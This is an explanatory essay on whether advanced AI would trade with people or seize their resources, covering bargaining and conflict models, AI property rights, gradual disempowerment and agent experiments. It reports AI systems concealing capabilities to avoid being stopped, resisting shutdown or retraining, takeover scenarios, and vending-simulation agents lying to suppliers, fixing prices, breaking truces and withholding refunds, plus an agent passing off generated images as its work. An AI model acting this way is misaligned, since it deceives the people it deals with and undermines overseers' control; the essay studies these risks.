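If R is above 60, the right side grows without limit as δ approaches 1, so a patient enough AI replaces people whatever the machines cost. Patience then works against people instead of protecting them. If R is below 60, no amount of patience makes replacement worthwhile unless the machines are so cheap that the initial theft covers their cost.

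The ruler could also tax people while it built the machines, and then good treatment today would be little evidence of good treatment later. For now, machines can't run a mine without human help, so R is low or negative. Thompson's argument therefore holds better now than it would in an economy of capable robots.

Thompson suggests that an AI might still want human miners because it would have better uses for its processing power, such as interstellar engineering, so people would have a comparative advantage in digging up zinc. But this argument needs Ricardo's condition that neither party can turn the other's resources into a better trading partner, and the table assumes that the AI can. Thompson also says that a self-sufficient AI "would have little reason to steal". This is true of an AI that wants nothing people have, but an AI that needs no human workers might still want the land people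 live on.

Mohseni finds the same pattern in biology. Partnerships between very unequal species can last a long time, but the stronger partner often drops the weaker one once it can manage alone. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria, the structures that supply most complex cells with energy, after acquiring another way to do an essential job they had done.

### Why a cheaper bargain can fail

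Even an AI that could win a fight would usually do better to get the same resources without one. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational states fight when war destroys things they could have shared. In his example, two parties have $100 to divide. Each can instead pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each party, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

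More generally, suppose A would win a fight with probability p, and the fight would cost the two sides c_A and c_B, measured as shares of what they are dividing. If neither side likes risk for its own sake, both prefer peace as long as A's share is between

p − c_A and p + c_B

This guarantees that a peaceful bargain exists, but not that people could live on it. Suppose an AI has a 97% chance of winning a war over all resources, and that by fighting it would lose the equivalent of 1% of those resources and people would lose 2%. The bargains that both sides prefer to war then leave people with between 1% and 4%. If people need 5% to feed themselves, they have no reason to accept any of these bargains, and the AI would rather fight than offer more. Fearon thinks disputes over things that nobody can divide, such as a throne, rarely explain wars, because states can usually compensate each other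 with money or other concessions. Survival needs are harder to bargain over, because half of what someone needs to survive is not enough to keep them alive.

People could get better terms by making a fight more damaging to the AI. In Mohseni's model, an AI that neither needs people nor cares about them leaves them as well off as they were before AI only if a fight would destroy a larger fraction of its potential output than the share of resources they need to stay that well off. Suppose they need 20% of resources and could destroy 30 units of output. If the AI could otherwise produce 100 units, they could destroy 30% of its output, which is enough. If it could produce 1,000, the same damage is only 3%, and the AI would no longer agree to give them 20%. The ability to do harm therefore protects people from an uncaring AI only if it grows with the AI's capability.

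**Hidden strength.** If both parties in the $100 example are certain of victory, each thinks a fight is worth $80, and no division satisfies them both. They could avoid this by sharing what they know, but each has reason to bluff or to keep its strengths secret. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Fearon argues that Japan couldn't correct the Russians' mistake, because they would not have believed its boasts and explaining how it planned to win might have ruined the plan.

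In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects such disagreements to be more common between people and AI systems. Nobody can turn a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory, and there is no record of earlier wars between them. Some people may also assume that AI systems will always obey, and so see no need to bargain. These are good reasons to expect uncertainty, but uncertainty would rule out a deal only if both sides were overconfident or one was very overconfident.

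Mohseni adds that people's safety rules could encourage an AI to hide its strength. Suppose people would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, and being allowed to continue is worth 100 to the AI. If a test catches 30% of attempts at concealment, the AI gains by hiding its abilities as long as the drawbacks of doing so amount to less than 70. An AI that cared about people could have the same incentive, so catching an AI hiding its abilities would not prove that it meant harm. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to stop an AI on capability alone.

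Two sides that agree on their chances of winning a war can still fail to reach a bargain if one of them is getting stronger. Suppose people and an AI divide 100 units this year and 100 next year. People would have an 80% chance of winning a war this year but only a 20% chance next year. War costs each side 10 units, and the winner of a war this year gets everything in both years.

Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 to people and 30 to the AI. If they instead agreed that people would get 80 units each year, people would have 160 and the AI 40, so both would be better off. But next year the AI could expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from a war, so it would not settle for the 20 it had promised to accept. People could then get at most 30. Even if the AI gave them all 100 units this year, they would end up with at most 130, so they do better to fight now.

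The AI would willingly commit to the original deal, since it also loses by fighting, but it can't because nobody will be able to enforce the deal once it is strong. A smaller shift in power wouldn't cause this problem. If people's chance of winning fell only to 70%, they could be sure of at least 60 units next year, and the AI could avoid a fight by giving them everything this year.

This seems the most serious of Fearon's problems for people and AI, because AI systems have been improving much faster than people or states do. Goldstein worries most about sudden jumps in ability and about AI systems that improve themselves, since gradual change leaves more time to adjust the terms. He points out that some bargains would themselves shift the balance of power, such as an AI agreeing to let people switch it off, which would weaken it, or people agreeing to let an AI improve itself, which would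 strengthen it. Each side would worry that even a small concession on such questions would lead the other to demand more.

Goldstein proposes measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they grow and letting AI systems take part in democratic politics. Mohseni suggests that people build mechanisms to hold an AI to its promises while they can still stop its development, because terms agreed later would reflect the AI's greater strength. But these mechanisms would have to keep working against an AI that may by then be smarter than the people who designed them.

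A bargain can also collapse if whoever attacks first has a large advantage. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose an AI would win with a probability of 65% if it attacked first and 35% if people did. No peaceful division of resources is stable if this 30-percentage-point gap exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. If war cost each side 10% of resources, at least one side would gain by attacking, whatever the division. If it cost them 20% each, some divisions would be stable. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages seldom make peace impossible by themselves, and more often leave so little room for agreement that other problems lead to war.

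Goldstein excludes AI systems that are dramatically stronger than people, because they would lose almost nothing in a fight. He compares them to a person who steps on an anthill. In Fearon's terms, p (the AI's probability of winning) would be close to 1 and the AI's own losses from fighting close to zero, so the AI would have no reason to leave people more than a tiny share of the resources, and it would lose little if bargaining failed.

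### Dividing effort between making and taking

An AI would not have to choose once and for all between trade and war. It could put some of its resources into production and some into weapons, guards or hacking tools, and people could do the same. The economist Jack Hirshleifer studied this choice in a series of models around 1990. Each side divides its resources between producing and fighting, and the two then split everything they have produced according to how hard they fought. If A and B are the amounts they put into fighting, the first side's share is

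A^m / (A^m + B^m)

where m measures how decisive an advantage in fighting is.

Suppose m is 1, an AI has 60 units of resources, people have 40, and each unit used for production makes one unit of output. If each side puts 25 units into fighting, neither can do better by changing its amount. The remaining 50 units make 50 units of output, and each side gets 25. Both would have been better off leaving each other alone, but the AI loses 35 of the 60 units it could have made, while people lose only 15 of their 40. Hirshleifer called such results the paradox of power. The poorer side has less to lose by giving up production, so it puts a larger share of its resources into fighting.

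Higher productivity can also make a party less inclined to fight. If both sides have 50 units of resources but the AI produces four times as much with each, it gives up four times as much output for every unit it puts into fighting. It puts about 21 units into fighting and people put in about 42, so people get two thirds of the output. The productivity gap here is a reason for the AI to keep its own resources in production, whereas the cat-video example treats such a gap only as a reason to seize the other side's energy.

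The paradox weakens if the AI is also much better at fighting, or if fighting is more decisive (a higher m). Suppose the AI has 99 units and people have one, which they spend entirely on fighting. If m is 1, the AI puts 9 units into fighting, and people end up with 9 of the 90 units produced, far more than they could have made themselves. If m is 4, the AI needs to put only about 3.3 units into fighting to win more than 99% of the output, and people get 0.8. Guerrillas who are hard to find may keep m low, while a cyberattack that disabled every defence at once would make it high.

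### Agents that gather power for other agents

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2017) examines whether an AI would invest in becoming strong enough to take things from others. He models a "jungle" economy, in which a stronger party can take everything a weaker one owns. An AI that only wants to make paperclips starts with no strength but can buy it. The AI takes from the weakest people first and uses what it gets to become strong enough to take from the next weakest.

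For example, let 100 units of resources be spread evenly among people whose strengths run from 0 to 1. An AI of strength y can take 100y units. If building that strength uses 40y² units, each increase in strength gains the AI more than it uses, so the AI keeps building until it has taken all 100 units and used 40. If building strength uses 100y² units, the AI stops at y = 0.5, where it has taken 50 units and used 25. The stronger half of humanity keeps its resources because taking them would use more than the AI would gain.

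Gans then argues that the paperclip AI may never start gathering power. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by building specialised AIs, and that becoming more powerful requires a specialist in gathering power. Once that specialist was stronger than its maker, it would take the maker's resources too, leaving none for paperclips. The paperclip AI would face the same control problem with the specialist that people face with the paperclip AI, so it would leave the specialist switched off. It could still safely build research AIs, because they would have no power to take anything. The paperclip AI would then get all its resources through voluntary trade, which couldn't leave people worse off.

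The paperclip AI might try to give the specialist the goal of fetching resources for it. Gans replies that the specialist could never be certain that its job was finished, so it might keep gathering power instead of switching itself off. He acknowledges that this argument fails if an AI can improve itself directly while keeping its original goal, because it then needs no specialist. Thompson assumes that an AI can control any agents it builds, so his games don't rely on Gans's argument.

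Gans's result also depends on betrayal being certain. Suppose the paperclip AI gets 1% of all resources from trade, and a specialist would definitely conquer the rest but might keep everything for itself. Shulman's comparison applies again, with the chance of loyalty replacing the chance of victory. If the AI's utility is proportional to its resources, it should build the specialist when the chance of loyalty is above 1%. With square-root utility, the chance has to be above 10%. An AI that already had half of all resources would need a chance above 50% with proportional utility, or 71% with square-root utility. A cautious or wealthy AI might well hold back for Gans's reason, but a poor one that valued every extra paperclip equally would build the specialist even if the specialist would probably betray it.

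## Whether property rights would keep AI in the market

An AI that owns nothing has little to lose by fighting, so it may try to seize resources even when it will probably fail. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving advanced AI systems something to lose by letting them make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. Almost every legal system already gives these rights to corporations, which also pursue goals of their own. The proposal requires only that AI systems respond to incentives, not that they be conscious.

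### A game without rights

At present the company that makes an AI owns it and may copy, alter or delete it. Salib and Goldstein consider an AI whose goals only partly match its owner's. Whatever it does for its own goals costs the owner money, so the owner would rather replace it with a system whose goals match better. The AI can foresee this, so it has reason to resist being replaced. Police and courts would side with the owner, so the AI also has reason to treat people in general as opponents.

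In their model of this conflict, each side either attacks the other or ignores it. People attack by shutting the AI down or retraining it, and the AI attacks by doing anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their goals. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI ignores people | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

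If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although both could have had 3,000 by leaving each other alone. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects its owner to shut it down.

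Only the ranking of the payoffs matters. If a surprise attack brought either side only 2,500, perhaps because attacks often failed, neither would have reason to break the peace. Salib and Goldstein also accept that people can switch off today's systems. Their game is about AI systems of moderate power, which could win or lose a fight.

### A right not to be deleted

A more modest reform would protect AI systems from the worst treatment, much as cruelty laws protect animals. Owners could still make an AI work for them but could not delete it. Salib and Goldstein suppose that under these rules an AI that obeys gets a payoff of 1,500 and its owners get 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to going to war, which would get it 1,000, and people prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI to its own goals, which would get them 3,000.

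This peace is fragile. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey and people need more than 3,000 to keep the arrangement, so together they need more than 4,000. If attacking a peaceful opponent yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have only that much to share with the AI, and no split would satisfy both. The AI might also doubt the promise, since people would gain more by breaking it. And if people became kinder and let the AI pursue its own goals, it would get 5,000 by attacking them but only 3,000 by staying peaceful.

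### Many small contracts

Ordinary trade involves a similar dilemma. The buyer and the seller would each do best by taking what the other offers and giving nothing in return. Courts solve this by making whoever breaks the contract pay. Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to have the same protection, so that an AI could, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time. The AI would also need property rights, so that its owner could not take what it earned, and the right to sue anyone who tried to destroy it.

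A contract between humans and AI not to go to war would be useless, because the winner could destroy the courts. But courts can enforce small contracts, and each one benefits both sides. In the model, every completed deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could get from a surprise attack.

The model makes peace look easier than it is. A side that attacks gets a total of 5,000 even if it has already traded for years, as though the attack wiped out everything it had earned. A real AI might keep its earnings, so it would compare the attack with the trade still to come. Salib and Goldstein also ignore discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds. But if δ is the discount factor from one deal to the next, trade that goes on for ever is worth

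3 / (1 − δ)

This exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. An AI that makes one deal a day would have to value next year at more than about 80% of this year, and hardly any AI would be patient enough if it made only one deal a year.

Trade with people could be worth much more than this. If an AI valued next year at 95% of this year, it would prefer trade worth more than 250 a year to a single gain of 5,000. Trade therefore has to bring in about 5% of the single gain every year to be the better choice. The model leaves out that the single gain also grows as trade makes people richer.

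Even when trade is worth more than an attack, each side will attack if it expects the other to. Let V be the total value of future trade to the AI and q the chance that people will trade peacefully. The AI does better to trade if

q > 1,000 / (V − 4,000)

If V is 10,000, a chance of one in six is enough, but if V is 5,001, the AI has to be 99.9% sure. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting rights before AI systems become dangerous. People would then be giving up profits they could have taken by force, which would be good evidence that they meant to cooperate.

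They also cite research on trade and peace between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today, and in an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make the idea plausible, but neither group in these cases could replace the other with machines.

### Law instead of shared values

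Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) starts with an AI that is too weak to take over the world and has aims its owner doesn't share. Without rights, it has reason to hide those aims or escape, but if it could own property, it could pursue them openly. An AI that wanted only paperclips and was about as capable as a person would do better to earn money and buy them than to steal, because getting caught would end its paperclip-making. An AI that shared people's aims could give them its earnings, so Barnett thinks the policy would do little harm if it proved unnecessary.

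A reader objects that an AI that can own property may still want things the law forbids, and will look for ways around the law wherever lawmakers draw the line. In the reader's example, an AI is in business with people who manage their part badly, and it secretly releases a deadly virus to get rid of them, despite a 40% chance of being caught. If the AI would double its wealth by succeeding and lose everything if caught, it would end up on average with 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times what it has now, so an AI that valued every dollar equally would go ahead. Barnett replies that, under well-chosen laws, most AI systems would have no good reason to harm people. That is fairly convincing for open robbery, but much less so for crimes that are hard to trace, because an AI with more property to lose will lose it only if someone catches it.

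Hanson made a broader case for law in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He argues that people choosing a country to move to would look for useful trading partners, cheap goods and safety from theft, and would care much less about the residents' values. He would judge robots the same way. Once robots far surpassed them, humans would be like pensioners abroad, living on savings with little labour to sell. They would be safe as long as the robots respected property, which Hanson thinks more likely if robots use the same law to keep the peace among themselves. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that people and robots should live among each other, so that many alliances include both.

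*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies that an AI that wanted people to be happy would be far better for them than one that merely traded with them. This is surely right, but Hanson's advice is most useful if nobody knows how to build such an AI. His more doubtful assumption is that robots that need property law for themselves would extend it to people. Slave-owning societies enforced contracts between owners while denying slaves the right to own property. Powerful AI systems could likewise protect one another's factories but not people's property. Even if they protected both, a pensioner with no savings would benefit little.

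### Peaceful accumulation

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the rights that give an AI a reason to keep the peace also let it grow rich. It could spend its wealth on weapons, political influence or making itself more capable. They reply that moderately powerful AI systems without rights would almost certainly fight anyway. In their view, rights increase the danger only if an AI uses them to become so strong that it neither fears nor needs people.

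To prevent this, they would attach duties to the rights. An AI could not invest in weapons or political influence, or improve its own abilities without human oversight. It might have to record how it used its compute and share copies of itself with regulators. Fines would depend on how much a violation helped the AI gain power, because many violations would do no immediate harm. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems any right to privacy, self-improvement or unrestricted self-copying.

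An AI could respect property rights and still buy farmland. In Korinek's long-run proposition, AI systems' lack of property is one of three conditions that would save people from dying out. Salib and Goldstein would remove that condition by letting AI systems own property. An AI that reinvested everything could come to own most of the world's wealth within a few decades without breaking any law. Salib and Goldstein accept that selling resources to AI systems would keep the peace only until AI systems had bought those resources. After that, AI systems would need some other reason to leave people alone, such as the value of human work.

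Like Smith, they think human work could stay valuable if AI systems were short of chips, but not if they were short of energy. They hope a capable AI would end an energy shortage itself, for instance by developing fusion power. That might work for energy, but new technology can't increase the supply of land.

They also think that people would withdraw AI systems' property rights if the systems attacked them. If so, an AI might expect to lose its property merely because people were frightened, or because it had bought more land than voters liked. An AI has less reason to rely on property rights the more easily people can withdraw them.

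### Korinek's three remedies

Korinek lists three policies that might protect people in a long-run race for fixed factors. The first is a subsistence income for everyone. Paying 8.2 billion people $3,000 a year each would cost about $25 trillion, roughly a fifth of current world output. Growth could make this affordable, and Korinek notes that technology may also reduce what people need. But payments would have to rise with the price of food and housing, because a fixed sum would buy less if AI systems bid up the price of land. Governments would also have to tax AI income wherever it moved.

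Reserving property for people would deal with the price of land more directly. A family that owned a field could eat what it grew, however much an AI would pay for the land. Korinek describes such rules as restricted property rights. To last, they would presumably have to stop people from selling or mortgaging their land or leasing it for long periods, and officials would have to watch for buyers acting for an AI. Owners would give up whatever an AI would have paid them.

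Native American land shows how quickly such a reserve can shrink. In 1887, the US Congress began dividing tribal reservations into private plots, which many owners could later sell, and opened much of the remaining land to settlers. By 1934, tribal land had fallen from about 138 million acres to 48 million.

Korinek's third remedy is to steer technological progress. Governments might favour machines that run on desert sunlight over ones that compete for farmland, or favour tools that make human workers more valuable. Salib and Goldstein propose a version of this, which is to stop AI systems from improving at certain tasks that people still do best. Regulators would have to predict years ahead which designs would hurt people. They would also need other countries to cooperate, since a company could otherwise build the banned machines abroad.

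A subsistence income, a land reserve and control over technology all require a government that keeps protecting people even when it no longer needs them.

### When governments stop needing taxpayers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives reasons to doubt that governments would do this. States treat their citizens fairly well partly because they depend on them for taxes, soldiers and officials. If AI systems did the work and fought the wars, governments would lose much of this incentive.

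Suppose a school costs a government 100 and raises its pupils' lifetime wages by 500. With a 30% tax on wages, the government gets back 150. If AI reduces the wage gain to 100, the government gets back only 30 and loses money on the school, though voters could still insist on keeping it.

Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI profits to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue. A rentier state can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without needing much from anyone else. A government funded by AI could do the same, even if people still owned all the AI companies. It might pay everyone a generous income, but those who lived on it could no longer put pressure on the government by withholding taxes or going on strike. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution therefore makes the state responsible for protecting people just as it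 is becoming less dependent on them.

People could lose resources without any theft. At first they might grow richer while controlling a smaller share of the economy. Later, AI systems or the companies that run them could outbid people for land and energy, and a government that no longer needed its citizens might not step in.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People also organise and resist, and they react to what they expect AI to do as well as what it has already done, so a political crisis might come long before governments stopped needing them. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* similarly argues that voters who oppose wealth taxes today might feel differently about rich people who lived for ever and did no work.

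Some critics doubt that the outcome would be so bad, or so hard to reverse. A reader commenting on *Gradual Disempowerment* thinks at least one shareholder, taxpayer or corrupt politician would probably end up rich and able to decide what to consume. This is a good objection to the idea that everyone would lose control, but it would not comfort the majority who owned no shares. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to AI systems with good aims could be an improvement, because people are often selfish and incompetent. It also suggests that people could deal with gradual problems as they appeared, whereas a sudden takeover might not be apparent until it was too late to respond.

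Oil states give some support to both sides. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, so a government can have a large income from oil and still answer to voters. But Norwegians also staff their country's offices, police and army. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over that work too, and to help governments predict and suppress protests. If they are right, people would have to resist while governments still needed them. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, which largely agrees with them, finds no good solution among those proposed so far.

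### The legal standing of AI agents

Salib and Goldstein write that under current law, AI systems have neither rights nor duties and belong to their makers like other software. No country is known to let an AI own property in its own name. At least three American states, Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024), have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, which it would need to own anything. These laws don't stop an AI from controlling money, for example by holding the key to a cryptocurrency account, but it could not go to court if somebody emptied the account.

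Legal identity for AI agents would raise practical problems. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, ask what legal infrastructure would give these agents reason to behave well, and how the legal boundary of the firm would have to change. They stress that developers can't be sure what an AI agent is trying to achieve, and that language models may not have stable preferences. Fines might therefore not work, because they deter only agents that want to avoid losing money.

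A court would also have to know which agent to fine. Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as one player and leave open how to count them. If one of a million identical copies broke a contract, a judge would have to decide whether the other copies' money could pay the damages. The special corporation proposed in *How to Count AIs* is one possible answer, because agents would hold their resources through a company that a court could identify.

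One objection to AI personhood is that people could use it to avoid liability. Suppose a delivery company hired a legally independent AI to run its vans, and one van caused $5 million in injuries. If the AI owned only $50,000, the victims could recover only that much from it, and the company could argue that it was not responsible. Shell companies already cause similar problems. Lawmakers could require AI systems to carry insurance, but keeping AI as property is a simpler solution because the owner remains responsible.

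Salib and Goldstein answer that rules aimed at human owners will fail once AI systems can act without human oversight. Suing the owner of an escaped AI might compensate its victims, but it would not stop the AI. If lawmakers made an AI and its developer jointly liable for any damage, the developer would want to be able to shut the AI down at the first sign of trouble. Salib and Goldstein think the fear of being shut down is an AI's main reason to fight.

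## What present AI agents do when they can earn, spend or take

Present AI agents can't legally own anything, and nearly all of them work on tasks that people set, so nobody has yet observed an independent AI choosing between working and stealing. Researchers have instead given agents freelance projects, shops to run and a limited supply of energy. AI companies have also reported cases in which agents used computers in ways nobody had authorised.

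An agent that makes money because its operator told it to is doing its job. It would be gathering resources for itself if it wanted them for a purpose nobody had given it, for example if it kept acquiring chips after finishing its work. Success at the assigned job is evidence of what an AI with its own goals could do, but it is not evidence that any present system has such goals.

### Freelance projects

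The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can do paid freelance work to a professional standard. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes its 240 real projects, which come from 23 fields, including architecture, game development and video animation. The projects took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $580 each.

Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives later results for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 models. The newest figures come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The last column of the table shows what an agent would earn per attempt if clients paid the average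 human price for accepted work and nothing for the rest.

| Agent | Projects accepted | Income per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent, October 2025 | 2.5% | $15 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $49 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $92 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | $121 |
| Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | $124 |
| Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% | $241 |

The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, although it finished most of them for less. If every attempt had cost the full $150, Fable 5 would have lost money on average, while Fable 5.2 would have made about $90 an attempt. An AI could therefore probably pay for its own compute by freelancing, at least until competition from copies pushed prices below what people charge.

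Real freelancing is also harder than these tests. Brand and Burnham point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job. The agents received a complete brief and all the files, and did not have to find a client or agree on a price.

Some agents delivered work that looked better than it was. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model of the room, and the attractive picture it delivered came from an image generator. Evaluators could discover this by opening the 3D file, but an automated judge often missed such problems, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects while people accepted 6.25%. If AI systems bought work from one another, a seller might often get paid for work that a person would reject.

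### A simulated job market

Freelancers also have to compete for work. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates this on a platform that posts 16 jobs in each of 100 rounds. In each round, an agent can either bid for jobs or give up that round's income to train a skill. The platform chooses winners by price and reputation, with some randomness, and agents can't see their rivals' skills or bids.

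Eight language models from 2025 competed with two simple programs, one that always bid 80% of the client's budget and one that always bid 90%. The table shows the two most successful models, the least successful, the one that trained most, and both programs.

| Agent | Market share | Earnings | Average winning bid, as a share of the client's budget | Rounds spent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0% | $727 | 55% | 2.9% |
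| GPT-5 | 14.2% | $703 | 74% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | $494 | 73% | 13.0% |
| Program bidding 90% | 7.1% | $375 | 91% | 20.8% |
| Program bidding 80% | 5.2% | $284 | 80% | 11.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.7% | $212 | 86% | 0% |

Seven of the eight models earned more than both programs. GPT-OSS-120B did best by charging little more than half of what clients were willing to pay, which won it 93% of the jobs it bid for. Llama 4 never trained and failed to follow a consistent strategy across rounds.

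The other models were also inconsistent, sometimes reasoning carefully about the market and sometimes falling back on generic rules. When Chiu and colleagues told GPT-5 agents to consider their own strengths, their rivals and their long-term plans before each decision, the agents won 14.3% of the market, compared with 9.7% for GPT-5 agents given the better of two standard prompts. The agents with the fuller instructions also used slack periods better, training in 25% of rounds when job budgets collapsed to $1, up from 9% in normal times.

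Competition drove down prices, as the models of copyable labour predict. When the platform revealed the previous round's winning prices, agents undercut one another and trained less, and winning bids late in the simulation averaged 61% of the client's budget instead of 71%. But the agents didn't have to pay for compute, so they could charge prices at which a real AI might lose money.

Agents had little reason to improve their skills while clients paid a flat fee for any result. When pay depended on quality, a measure of how much clients benefited rose from 0.31 to 0.66, and the agents trained more on average. The agents' low investment in skills was therefore partly a sensible response to the platform's rules.

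Chiu and colleagues also found that a few agents could win most of the work, because one AI can do several jobs at once. In a market of agents that acted at random, the Gini coefficient (0 is complete equality, 1 is complete inequality) was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64. An AI with a small advantage might therefore earn much more than its rivals in a market with few types of job. However, the simulated agents' earnings were only a score, so the results are evidence of skill at competing but not of a wish to accumulate money.

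### Shops run by AI

In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Its instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests. But it lost money and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their value, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

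The second phase used newer models and gave Claudius software for keeping track of customers. The business expanded to New York and London, and Anthropic reported much better results, with few unprofitable weeks. But customers could still manipulate the agent, and it made legal mistakes.

A similar experiment in a newspaper's offices went worse. One agent ran a kiosk and another acted as its chief executive, and they started with $1,000. According to Futurism, the AI ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money. An AI that people could talk into such purchases would not accumulate much capital, even if it wanted to.

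By August 2025, agents were running seven real vending machines for Andon Labs. *Safety Report August 2025* (Andon Labs, 2025) gives their total revenue as more than $14,000. The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, but they couldn't fill the machines themselves and could pay Andon Labs to do it. On a very small scale, they were buying human labour because they had no robot to do the work.

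### Lies, truces and cartels

Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation, where they can run a business for longer without losing real money. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulated year in which an agent manages a vending machine, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to exploit it. Early in 2026, Opus 4.6 turned its starting $500 into about $8,000. Andon Labs had calculated that a good strategy could make roughly $63,000.

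Some of the more profitable models did business dishonestly. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reported that Opus 4.8 largely avoided the deception and power-seeking seen in earlier Claude models, although it still sometimes joined price cartels. It earned less than they had. The models may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that honesty reduced its profits.

The dishonesty returned with Fable 5 a month later. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model falsely told a supplier that another distributor had offered a lower price. The model also planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could control the competitor's prices. In other simulations by Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs.

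In another test, Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented quotes from competing suppliers and broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It refunded its customers only $8.54 over six simulated years.

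These methods fall between exchange and seizure. A supplier who lowers a price because of an invented quote has agreed to the sale, but only because of a lie. Keeping money that a customer should get back is closer to theft. Opus 5 also recognised that fixing prices might break US competition law but later proposed similar arrangements, which shows that knowing the law is not enough to make an agent obey it.

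The simulation makes dishonesty more attractive than it would be in a lasting business. Each run ends after a year, so an agent loses nothing if its dishonesty would have driven away customers and suppliers the year after. In this respect the agent resembles Thompson's impatient ruler. The agents also had instructions to make as much money as possible. Their conduct shows that they would deceive others to achieve an assigned goal, but there is no sign that they wanted the money for anything else.

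### Agents that need energy

A shopkeeping agent stays switched on even if its shop makes a loss. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, gave agents a more direct reason to earn. In most of their 24 separate simulated worlds, an agent that ran out of energy stopped for good. Each world had six agents running on GPT or DeepSeek models.

Each agent started with 38 units of energy. It used three units a day, plus 0.08 for every call to its language model. Agents could earn energy only by solving computer-security puzzles. Three were available each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and software checked the answers. Agents could also send messages, give energy to one another and elect a leader. The worlds lasted up to 25 days.

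In the 12 main worlds, agents started with 2,736 units of energy and earned another 944 by solving 62 puzzles, so earnings made up about a quarter of their supply. At their average rate of use, the initial supply would have lasted an agent about eight days. Agents survived for 11 days on average because they earned some energy, but not enough to cover their upkeep. The puzzles offered each day were worth 70 units, more than twice what six agents needed, so the agents would have survived if they had been better at solving them.

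Agents in these 12 worlds shared energy in 86 transfers, which averaged 1.6 units and totalled 14% of the energy they had earned. Thirty-four transfers went to agents that had too little energy for the next daily charge, and 30 of those agents survived it. Two worlds had no transfers. Zhang and Shang counted 20 loans across all 24 worlds, and their matched comparisons imply that 12 of these came from two worlds of GPT agents. Lending may therefore depend a good deal on the model and on how a particular group happens to behave.

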